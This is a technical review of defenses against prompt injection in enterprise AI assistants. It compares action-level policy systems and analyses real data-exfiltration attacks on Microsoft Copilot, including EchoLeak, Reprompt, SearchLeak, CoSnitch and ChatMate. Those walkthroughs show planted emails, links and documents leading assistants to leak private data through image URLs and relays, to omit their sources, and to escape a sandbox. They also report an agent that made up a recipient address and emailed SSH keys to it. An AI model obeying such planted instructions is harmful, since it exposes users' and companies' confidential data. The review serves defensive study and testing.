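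Palumbo and colleagues tested both rules with GPT-4.1-mini, which had access to classified files and an email tool. The attack was an outside document containing instructions to send out top-secret data. With only a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, no attack succeeded in any of three configurations, each tested five times, and the agent completed the harmless task every time.

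The five trials mainly confirm that FORGE intercepts the call, because a fixed rule gives the same verdict however the attacker words the request. They would be weak evidence for a filter, whose verdict can change with the wording. The harmless task only required the agent to email an internal report to an internal recipient, which was easy for the rules to allow, so the test gives little evidence of how much legitimate work they would block.

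### What action rules cost

A larger test on AgentDojo measured this drawback, running a GPT-4o agent five times in each configuration on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. One policy, taken from an earlier agent design called FIDES, forbids any consequential tool call once untrusted text is in the model's context. Palumbo and colleagues' own policy instead checks each call's arguments to determine whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source.

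In every row of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional protection | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with checks on arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

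FORGE checks the arguments of tool calls, which let agents complete almost twice as many tasks as they did under the FIDES policy, with nearly the same protection. For example, an assistant can still reply to a known supplier after reading a stranger's email. But agents completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with FORGE than without it.

The benchmark counted some tool calls that FORGE had blocked as successes in the table. Without those, the attack success rate was 0.3% with the FIDES policy and 0.2% with the argument checks. The remaining successes were all in the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

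The results also support combining fixed rules with defenses aimed at the model. Repeating the user's request, a low-overhead defense of the second kind, cut attack success from 25.2% to 14.1% on its own and raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 79.0% to 83.7%. Added to FORGE's argument checks, it cut attack success from 1.7% to 0.9% and raised task completion from 57.3% to 62.5%.

Action rules can also prevent ordinary mistakes. In a customer service test, Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's written policy into rules and had FORGE return the reason whenever it blocked a call. Average task success for three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although the agents had the written policy both times. In a separate system for researching drug side effects, agents consulted a restricted database without approval 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE, they never did, and their answers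 were just as accurate. The company could use the same kind of rule to require a recorded approval before the assistant confirms a payment.

In the airline test, the median check took less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from agents retrying after FORGE blocks a call. On AgentDojo, the argument checks increased the average run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

FORGE can guarantee that the agent follows the policy only if every action passes through the monitor and the records of what influenced each action are complete. The policy also has to be right. A language model can translate a company's written rules into Datalog, but it may leave out a condition, so someone needs to check the translation.

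### Labeling whole sources

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called SEAGENT that uses simpler labels. Developers label each tool and document database once, as trusted or unfiltered and as general or personal, and rate each tool's sensitivity. During a request, SEAGENT builds a graph of how information moves between tools, databases and agents, and blocks any path that a policy forbids.

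Two of the default policies would affect the company assistant. One blocks all email after the agent has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data, even if no untrusted text is involved. The other blocks every tool above low sensitivity after the agent has retrieved anything from an unfiltered database.

The assistant's index contains strangers' emails and web pages, so the company would have to label it unfiltered. Because sending email is not a low-sensitivity action, the assistant could then never retrieve a passage and send an email in response to the same request. Moving approved policies into a separate, trusted database would help with some questions, but not with replies to suppliers.

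SEAGENT reduced attack success to zero on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without protection, 39.1% of attacks on the same agent succeeded on AgentDojo, and poisoned databases caused one kind of harm in up to 80% of attempts on InjecAgent.

However, Ji and colleagues measured task success on other benchmarks. On 214 tasks from API-Bank, SEAGENT did about as well as the unprotected agent and wrongly blocked only two. FORGE's results with the similar FIDES policy suggest that SEAGENT would block many more legitimate tasks on AgentDojo.

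In both wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent these false alarms, but anyone who edits Wikipedia could then influence what the agent writes in a health record.

SEAGENT's approach to memory is more convincing. It clears the agent's context after each request, so one untrusted page doesn't restrict the agent indefinitely. Before the next request, a model selects the old entries the agent needs, and SEAGENT restores the labels of their sources. A stranger's claim about a supplier's bank details would therefore still be labeled untrusted. With this memory, the agent averaged 68.3% accuracy on API-Bank, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent.

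### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL and FIDES both build the separation into the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the model first writes a program to complete the task, and ordinary software can then analyze the program's steps and how data flows through them.

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model reads only the user's request and decides which tools to call, in what order. The other model processes untrusted text but cannot call tools. CaMeL also records the source of each value. FIDES enforces information-flow rules inside the planner and can hide tool results from it so that hostile text in them does not affect the plan.

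Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to find a supplier's latest message and confirm the delivery date. CaMeL's planning model writes a program that searches the inbox, has a second model extract the date, and sends the confirmation. If the email contains an instruction to send out the contract, that instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email.

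The email can still change the date. Ji and colleagues used this weakness to attack CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, and CaMeL let the attacker in while following its plan. A rule against using IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the daughter's real ID.

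Later tests of both designs come from researchers comparing them with their own systems. For example, the 33.2% task completion for FIDES in the AgentDojo table comes from Palumbo and colleagues, who enforced the FIDES policy through FORGE instead of running the original agent. The original agent's planner might complete more tasks by hiding untrusted results.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL completed none with any of four models. A fixed plan is a serious disadvantage on such tasks, but 22 of the 60 requests included the action and every detail it needed. An agent that plans in advance should complete at least some of those, so part of the failure may come from how CaMeL worked with these tools and models.

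### Choosing which sources may supply a value

Ma and colleagues' own system, ROPE, lets the agent change its plan but restricts where important values can come from. Developers first list the tool parameters that could cause harm, such as an email's recipient. For each request, a model that reads only trusted input decides which sources may supply each of these values. Ordinary code then checks every value before the tool runs.

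Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a delivery schedule to Maria at the supplier, using the address in her latest email. ROPE would accept an address that appears in the employee's request or in an email from Maria's verified account. A stranger can sign an email with Maria's name, but the mail system records the real sender, so ROPE would reject any address found only in that email.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, the unprotected agent completed 46.7% of harmless tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of harmless tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 18.3% of harmless tasks with DRIFT, which compares its actions with a plan based on the request, and 15.0% with PFI, which hides untrusted text from the planner. In one case, PFI's planner couldn't read the recipient's address, so it made one up and emailed the user's SSH keys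 to it.

Filters did poorly in this test. ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced attacks, but agents using them completed at most about 15% of harmless tasks. PromptGuard 2 preserved task completion, but attacks could still succeed more than 46% of the time. On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 had stopped more than half of the attacks with little loss of task completion, so its usefulness depends heavily on the application.

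Ma and colleagues also had a model rewrite the attacks to get past each defense. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, this raised attack success against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect on ROPE, because rewording a stranger's email doesn't change who sent it.

ROPE guarantees only that a value came from a permitted source, so an attack can still steer the agent toward the wrong permitted value. ROPE also doesn't restrict the text of emails the assistant writes, so a planted sentence could put a wrong delivery date in a message to the right person. And if a thief takes over Maria's email account, anything the thief sends from it will count as coming from Maria.

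### Tool servers that cannot tell who is calling

A rule about who may use a tool is useless if the tool's server can't identify the caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) examines this problem in MCP. An MCP server holds the credentials for a service such as email, and the service authenticates only the server. A model can't reliably pass along a user's identity, so many servers ask for authorization once and save it for later calls.

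Suppose the finance director signs in to the company's mail tool, and the server saves that authorization. A salesperson's AI assistant then calls the same server. If the server doesn't check who is calling, it may search the director's mailbox or send mail in the director's name, even though no one has stolen a password. Any program that can reach the server over the network might do the same.

Huang and colleagues analyzed 6,137 MCP servers and found insecure authorization in 2,846 of them (46.4%). Some servers made no authorization check, while others saved an authorization and reused it for any caller. A smaller number tied the authorization to the caller. Insecure authorization was also common among popular projects. In a separate review of 87 widely used MCP projects, they found eight with flaws that could let an attacker remotely run commands on the server.

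The 46.4% figure comes from automated code analysis supported by selective tests on running servers, so it doesn't mean an attacker could break into nearly half of all installations. A server that accepts connections only from a well-configured gateway is much safer than the same server on an open network.

For the company assistant, each tool server should check the employee's token on every call and accept connections only from the gateway. If a server can't check individual users, the company can run a separate copy for each employee or do without the tool. An administrator can test the setup by signing in as one user and then calling the tool as another. The server should reject the call or prompt the second user to sign in.

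### Asking the employee

If a rule would block too much legitimate work, the gateway can ask the employee to decide. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can allow a call, refuse it or send it to a person for review, but gives no test results. SEAGENT can also ask the user, and shows the path the information took and a short explanation of the risk. It blocks the call by default, but the user can allow it once or always allow the same pattern.

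Letting users permanently turn off confirmation is dangerous. An employee who is tired of confirming replies to suppliers may do so after a harmless message, and the agent may then reply to a hostile email without asking. Any exception should name a specific recipient and expire after a few weeks.

People also get used to approving confirmation requests, and few would keep reading them carefully when almost all are harmless. Suppose the rule against combining untrusted text and sensitive data holds 600 messages a day for confirmation, and there is one real attack a week. In a company of 2,000 employees, each would get about 75 requests a year, and only one request in 3,000 would be hostile. The average employee would face a real attack about once in 40 years.

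Checking arguments first would reduce the number of approval requests. The gateway could allow replies to a supplier's known address and ask the employee only about new recipients or unexpected attachments, which would also make the remaining requests easier to judge. Ordinary code should copy the recipient, the attachment names and the text into each request directly from the tool call, because a hostile email could also influence a summary written by the model.

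Attackers can also target the person who confirms an action. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness as a factor in two of the 11 real attacks they studied. Even a careful employee may not know whether the bank account in a message is correct.

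## Blocking the routes by which data leaves: flaws found in Microsoft Copilot

A rule on outgoing email checks only what an assistant sends through its mail tool. Data can also leave through the answer on the employee's screen, because the answer may contain links and images that a browser can open only by contacting another server.

### How an answer carries data out

A web address can carry data, because the browser sends the full address to the server it names, and most servers log the addresses they receive. A hostile email could get the company assistant to write a link with a contract price at the end of the address. If the employee clicks the link, whoever runs that server can read the price in the log. If the assistant puts the price in an image's address instead, no click is needed, because the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the employee may notice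 only a broken picture.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that such requests can also happen in the background, for instance when software previews a link. Some assistants open web pages themselves, so the request goes out from the assistant's servers and never passes through the employee's browser.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported URL-based data exfiltration to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In May of that year, Microsoft restricted the images that Bing Chat could load. Later flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants let data get past restrictions of this kind.

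### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, developed EchoLeak, the single-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. This business version of Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats, much like the company assistant, but it could not send email on its own. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past one control after another.

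The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier to keep prompt injections away from the model, but Aim's researchers wrote their instructions as if to the employee and never mentioned an AI, so the email looked like ordinary office mail. Ravia adds that developers have too few examples of real attacks to train such classifiers well. A stricter classifier would have caught more of these emails but also blocked more genuine customer requests. Labeling every outside email as untrusted on arrival and storing it in a separate index would have been more dependable, because neither step requires judging the email's wording.

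The next control was permissions: Copilot answered only employees, and only from what each could read. This check worked as designed but didn't stop the attack, because the employee was allowed to read both the stranger's email and the private files. The researchers also made the email long and covered many office topics in it, so that different passages would match different questions. Suppose such an email yields 40 passages, and each ranks in the assistant's top five results for one question in 200. If no two passages match the same question, the email reaches the model in a fifth of the employee's questions, or about once a day for someone who asks five. A retriever that searched outside mail only when the employee asked about it would have left the email out for most of those questions.

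Once the email and the private files were in the same input, only the model's training could stop it from applying the email's instructions to the files. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He wants a narrower term than "prompt injection" because programmers developed a specific defense against stack overflows after distinguishing them from other memory errors. A taint rule could have stopped this leak if it treated an answer containing an outside address as a message to an outsider. A rule that covered only the mail tool would have missed it.

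Copilot also deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but the code that did this missed some link formats that the display software recognized. It would have blocked those links if it had used the same parser as the display software and kept only approved elements, instead of searching the text for forbidden ones.

The remaining barrier was the browser's Content Security Policy, a list, supplied by a website, of the servers from which its pages may load images, fonts and other content. Copilot's list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include some Microsoft services. One of these, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch content from any server on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker. An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint and required the employee to accept an invitation, but the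 Teams version required no action from the employee. Excluding services that fetch content from other servers would have blocked both versions.

Copilot normally names its sources, which might have revealed the email. The researchers included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot followed the instruction. If ordinary code had listed the retrieved passages beside the answer, the model could not have left the email out.

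Microsoft's advisory, CVE-2025-32711, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. Customers had nothing to install. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Ravia shows that the attack worked but doesn't report how often. His company sells a product against such attacks, which is a reason for caution about his claim that existing guardrails don't address them. His claim that no setting could have protected a customer matters more to a buyer. If he is right, companies that used Copilot carefully were as exposed as any others for the roughly four months the repair took.

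### Four later flaws

In 2026, researchers disclosed four more ways to take data out of Copilot. The security company Varonis disclosed three of them, all of which begin when someone clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer product, that used a link containing a prompt. Copilot ran the prompt as if the user had typed it. Copilot's safeguard against putting private details into web addresses applied only to the first request, not to repeats. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so the opening prompt gave little indication of what data the attacker would eventually take.

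*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports the same kind of entry in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The data was carried out in the address of an image. Microsoft neutralized such images only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The Content Security Policy allowed requests to Bing, and a Bing feature running on Microsoft's servers then requested the attacker's address.

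Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) also targets Copilot Personal. An undocumented setting made the prompt in a link run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. The prompt could then have Copilot search the user's connected mail, files and calendar and open a web address containing the results.

The ChatMate attack, developed by the security company Rubrik, started with a Word document that contained invisible instructions. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) reports that the attack took effect when an employee uploaded the document for an ordinary task. Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), a safety layer refused code that looked suspicious, but it judged the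 code by its apparent purpose, which an attacker can disguise. The attacker's code then broke out of the sandbox onto a server that did have internet access. From there, the attacker could send prompts to the employee's Copilot, read the full answers and decide what to ask next.

| | Reprompt (January) | SearchLeak (June) | ChatMate (August) | CoSnitch (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal |
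| Entry point | Link | Link | Uploaded document | Link, plus a separate flaw that enters through a web page |
| Data reached | Username, location, past conversations | Email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Whatever the employee's Copilot could read | Connected mail, files and calendar, chat history, memory |
| Exit route | Copilot opens a web address | Image in the answer, relayed by Bing | Connection from the server outside the sandbox | Copilot opens a web address |
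| Repair | Microsoft patched it by the time of disclosure | Microsoft fixed its own servers | Microsoft patched it in June, before disclosure | Microsoft fixed its own servers on August 18 |

Severity scores are a poor guide to how these flaws compare. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. CoSnitch, in the consumer product, scored 8.8 (TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). ChatMate also scored 8.8. Callahan, in Forkast, places that flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service, the Microsoft system that runs such sandboxes. A company's exposure depends more on what its employees' accounts can open than on these scores.

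Nobody has reported criminal use of SearchLeak or CoSnitch. This is fairly weak evidence that there was none, because a CoSnitch request looked on the network like any other request Copilot makes to open a page and summarize it. Microsoft could more easily check for use of EchoLeak, whose requests passed through Microsoft's Teams service.

### Links and documents

In the three link cases, the hostile text arrived where the user's question normally goes. The retriever treated it as the user's request and fetched documents the user was allowed to read. Screening the corpus or filtering retrieved passages would not have helped, because the attack began outside the corpus. Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text would not have helped either, because these instructions appeared to come from the user.

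To prevent this, the application should show text that arrives in a link as a draft in the question box and run it only when the employee presses Enter. This adds one keystroke and breaks bookmarks and shortcuts that run a saved question. It also depends on employees reading the draft, so the software could refuse very long ones.

EchoLeak began with a retrieval failure, since Copilot retrieved a stranger's email as material for an answer and then followed the instructions in it. ChatMate was only partly a retrieval failure. Copilot also treated a document as instructions, but the employee had uploaded that document, so the retriever didn't need to select it.

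Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a closer parallel to EchoLeak, a set of flaws that Rehberger found in both the enterprise and consumer versions of Copilot. In one demonstration, an employee opened a shared Word document and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot search the employee's mail and leak a message through a formatted preview of a web page. Microsoft resolved the main flaw, CVE-2026-24299, on March 5, 2026, about 20 weeks after his first report. CoSnitch took even longer to resolve, from December 2025 to August 2026.

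Part of CoSnitch also arrived through a document: if a user asked Copilot to summarize a hostile web page, instructions on the page could write to Copilot's permanent memory. Rehberger had shown a similar attack on the enterprise product, where a planted memory made Copilot leak passwords the user mentioned in later conversations. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to this memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company investigating such a leak might find no record of how it began.

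### Rendering nothing from outside automatically

Rehberger argues that developers can realistically enforce a rule only at the point where data leaves. An assistant that reads email needs both private data and text from strangers, but ordinary code can control what the browser loads.

The simplest rule is to load nothing from outside until the employee asks for it. The company assistant would show a web image as a gray box labeled with its server's name, and a link as text with its full address. This would have stopped the no-click version of EchoLeak and the image request in SearchLeak. An employee could still have clicked an EchoLeak link, though a long string of odd characters after the server's name might have made a careful employee hesitate.

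The rule has to cover more than images. Rehberger found that Copilot's preview removed ordinary images but still loaded other external resources, including fonts. A list of permitted elements, such as headings, tables and plain text, is safer than a list of banned ones because it also blocks elements the developers didn't think to ban.

Other software may load content after the assistant has sent its answer. Many messaging apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, and PromptArmor warns that an assistant answering through such an app can leak data without a click. Willison (2024) relays Rehberger's advice that Slack apps turn off previews for the messages they post, which takes very little effort.

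Requiring a click to load images is less convenient for employees. An answer comparing two office chairs would at first have no pictures, and a supplier's newsletter would look broken. Employees asking about policies and contracts would hardly notice the change.

### Allowing few destinations

Some outside content is worth loading, so the company needs a list of permitted servers. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both succeeded because a permitted server passed requests on to a forbidden one. The list that Ravia published for Copilot has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a domain. Bing was already on the list in 2025, a year before Taler reported the leak through it. Reviewing every listed service after EchoLeak might have revealed that route sooner.

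Taler recommends such a review. Any service that fetches an address supplied by the user could be used to send data out, even if its owner is reputable. Rehberger also found that Copilot's list differed between Word, Excel and SharePoint, and that some versions were very permissive. For the company assistant, the list could contain one server that holds only the company's own images and fetches nothing from elsewhere. Someone would then have to copy useful pictures to that server, and charts from other sites wouldn't appear.

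A Content Security Policy also restricts only the browser. In Reprompt and CoSnitch, Copilot itself opened the attacker's address, and in ChatMate the connection came from a server. The same list of allowed destinations therefore has to apply to every machine that can make requests for the assistant. In ChatMate, the attacker controlled the server, so separate network equipment would have had to enforce the list. If extended this way, destination control is the only one of the four output controls that could have interrupted all five attacks.

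A short list of trusted sites doesn't suit an assistant that researches suppliers on the open web. OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address that ends in an employee's contract price would not be in the crawler's records. For an unrecorded address, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

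This check limits a leak without eliminating it, because the choice of page can itself convey information. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that leaked text one character at a time through prepared addresses. If the crawler has recorded 1,000 pages on an attacker's site, each page the assistant opens can reveal at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A contract of 20,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take about 16,000 requests, but a six-digit security code would take only two. Limiting the number of pages the assistant can open per answer would therefore protect the contract but not the code.

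The check will warn users about some legitimate pages. A supplier's order page with a unique number in its address will never be in a public index, so an employee who tracks orders would see a warning every time. The company could reduce these warnings by approving its main suppliers' order pages, after confirming that those pages don't redirect.

### Cleaning the answer before it appears

The safeguard in the SearchLeak case would have worked if it had acted before the image reached the browser. Taler advises cleaning the text as it is displayed and treating partial output as untrusted. The gateway could check each block of text before releasing it, though this would add the short delays that come with any check on a streamed answer.

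Another option is to display the answer as plain text while the model writes, then add formatting once the answer passes the check. Plain text can't make the browser request anything. Employees would see raw symbols and unformatted tables for a few seconds, but the first word would appear as quickly as before.

The check also has to run on every answer and every request. Reprompt succeeded because the safeguard covered only the first request, a limit Varonis guesses was chosen for speed. If checking one address takes 5 milliseconds and the assistant opens ten pages for a question, skipping nine of the checks would save 45 milliseconds, which is too little for an employee to notice.

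Cleaning does nothing about data that leaves without appearing in an answer, as in CoSnitch and ChatMate.

### Keeping outside and private text apart

The last control acts before the model writes anything. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into tiers of trust and drawing each answer from a single tier, using internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. They say this design would prevent EchoLeak.

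Their summary table, however, marks this control as failing to stop a leak that requires no click. They ran no experiments, so they tested neither claim. The text seems right about files, because an email can't make the model copy a contract that is never in the same input. But Ravia lists the whole chat history among the data at risk. If an employee discusses a merger with Copilot and then asks about a stranger's email in the same conversation, the input contains both, even though the retriever returned only the email. The separation therefore has to cover earlier messages and memory as well as retrieved passages.

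It would not have stopped the link attacks, whose instructions came in as the user's question and needed only private data to do harm.

This control inconveniences users the most because, like the taint rules, it interferes with any task that needs an outside email and a private file together. Comparing a supplier's new offer with the existing contract would take two conversations, which is tolerable for a monthly contract review but not for someone who handles supplier email all day.

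The company could apply the separation by default and lift it when an employee selects a particular email and file. While producing that answer, the assistant would not load outside content, open web pages or send mail. A hostile email could still distort the comparison, but it would have no way to send the contract out.

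## Testing a gateway and setting its thresholds

The company has chosen controls for each stage but doesn't know how often they fail on its own email and wiki pages. To find out, testers have to attack the assistant and measure how much ordinary work the controls disrupt.

### Deciding what the attacker can do

An attack success rate means little unless testers state what the attacker could write, what feedback they received, how much they knew about the defenses, and how many tries they had. For the company assistant, testers could describe three attackers. A stranger sends up to 100 emails and sees only the replies. A thief with one employee's password edits up to ten wiki pages. A dishonest employee asks 50 questions a day for a week.

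Testers should judge an attack by its effect. The stranger succeeds, for example, if a contract file reaches an outside mailbox, whatever the assistant displays. For open-ended attacks, the person who plants the document shouldn't see the test questions. The company will probably have to write these tests itself, since Xu and colleagues found almost no evaluations centered on such attacks.

Testers should also know the defenses and adapt their attacks to them. Defenses that looked strong against fixed sets of attacks have failed against adaptive attackers. In the tests reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attackers succeeded up to 50% of the time.

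Failing to find a successful attack does not, by itself, show that a gateway is secure. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that, in most configurations, never found a partial success to build on, and notes that this is not evidence of robustness. Testers can run the same attacks on an unprotected copy of the assistant. If the attacks fail there too, the test hasn't measured the gateway's effect. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

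### Testing each control, then the whole system

Testers should first try each control with the others switched off. For the tool gateway, they can replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden action, such as sending a contract to an unknown address. The rules should hold even when an attacker fully controls the model. For the passage filter, they can run it on a labeled set of hostile and harmless passages and score the results.

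Testers then attack the whole system, because the same attack may get past several controls that each worked when tested separately. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both. But an email that reads like ordinary office mail may get past both for the same reason.

The company should test the gateway just as carefully on harmless work. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the tool calls from benchmark tasks with known solutions, without a language model, so every output was known to be harmless. The company could do the same with a few hundred recorded tasks. It should count both flagged outputs and failed tasks, because one false alarm can stop a task. In Liu's test, ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard,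 gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

The company has to repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the corpus or a filter. A new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. Importing a supplier's technical manuals, which are full of instructions, may increase false alarms even if the filter is unchanged. Retraining a filter can also make its old threshold useless. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

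Uber has a sensible routine for policy changes, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). Uber tests each new policy on clear-cut examples, attacks and real traffic, leaving out the examples that prompted the change. It then runs the policy in log-only mode before letting it block anything. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions in production, but they evaluated it only against attacks typed by users, so the result doesn't cover hostile documents.

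### Why most alarms are false

Suppose five of the 50,000 passages that the assistant retrieves each day are malicious. The passage filter detects 90% of malicious passages and has a 1% false-positive rate. Each day, it catches 4.5 malicious passages on average and flags about 500 harmless ones (1% of 49,995), so fewer than 1% of the passages it flags are malicious.

In general, if π is the share of passages that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

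πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Here π is 0.0001, so even a small f produces far more false alarms than attacks produce real ones. Precision is the share of all alarms that are real.

The filter can still be useful for blocking despite its low precision. It drops about 111 harmless passages for every malicious one it stops. If the retriever can replace a dropped passage with the next best one, most employees won't notice, and a stolen contract does much more harm than 111 slightly worse answers. The tradeoff is poor when only one page holds the answer, as with the Paris hotel limit.

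Reviewing 504 alarms a day by hand, at two minutes each, would take almost 17 hours. A stricter threshold reduces this work but misses more attacks. The detection rates below are invented to show the trade-off.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 50 | 4.0 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 5 | 3.0 | 37.5% |

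The company can use two thresholds, dropping passages that exceed the loose one and sending people only those that exceed the strict one. To show at 95% confidence that the strict threshold's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 harmless passages with no false alarms. The assistant retrieves more than that in a day, so the hard part is labeling them, but people can label only the passages the filter flags.

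Checking fewer passages also helps. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting some checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger share of the cases. Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 passages a day before sending outside email, and these include four of the five malicious ones. A filter with the original rates would raise an average of 3.6 real alarms and ten false ones a day, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real. The fifth malicious passage, which might contain false bank details, would go unchecked.

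The company has to guess how many passages are malicious, so it should calculate precision for a range of values. About 8% of alarms would be real at 50 malicious passages a day, and 0.2% at one a day.

Common measures hide this problem. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking texts by risk from deciding which to block while keeping false alarms low. AUROC measures only the ranking. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the runs were attacks. Attacks on the company assistant are 200 times rarer.

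### How published scores mislead

A vendor can make a filter look better by choosing a new threshold for each test set. A real gateway can't switch thresholds this way, because an incoming email isn't labeled with the test set it resembles. Publishing a detection rate without the false-positive rate at the same threshold is also misleading, since a filter that flags everything detects every attack. Scores will be too high if the test examples, or close copies of them, were in the training data.

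Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, tried to avoid these faults in a test of their own product. They combined 16 public benchmarks for a total of 12,111 samples. They trained the detector on four fifths of the samples and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until they had tested every sample. They used one threshold for all 16 benchmarks and set it to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%.

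| Threshold | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | F1 score | False alarms a day on the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 500 |
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | 2,100 |

The last column applies the measured rates to 50,000 passages. A buyer who compared only F1 scores would choose the second threshold, which raises four times as many false alarms. The second threshold scores higher on F1 because most of the test samples were attacks (the reported figures imply about 73%). This is also why 99.6% of the alarms at the first threshold were real. With the same detection and false-positive rates on the company assistant, about 1% of alarms would be real.

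Tuning a threshold for one dataset can also raise the score on it substantially. On BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injection, Gate scored 80.2% at the common threshold and ranked seventh of 16 systems. With a threshold chosen for BIPIA, it scored 91.9%, ahead of the best competitor's 88.0%. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the test samples overstates the result.

They handled leakage less completely. They ran a second version of the test that kept near-duplicates together, so that copies could not be split between the training and test data, but the headline figures come from the version without this protection. The paper also gives two accounts of which data they used to choose the common threshold. Only 12.6% of the samples were indirect injections, and the test did not cover adaptive attackers or poisoned memory. The paper is still much easier to judge than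 most vendor claims because it states the threshold rule and the false-positive rate.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) also tested their own detector in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. It caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections, but they reported that at least 27.1% of that test set overlapped the detector's training data.

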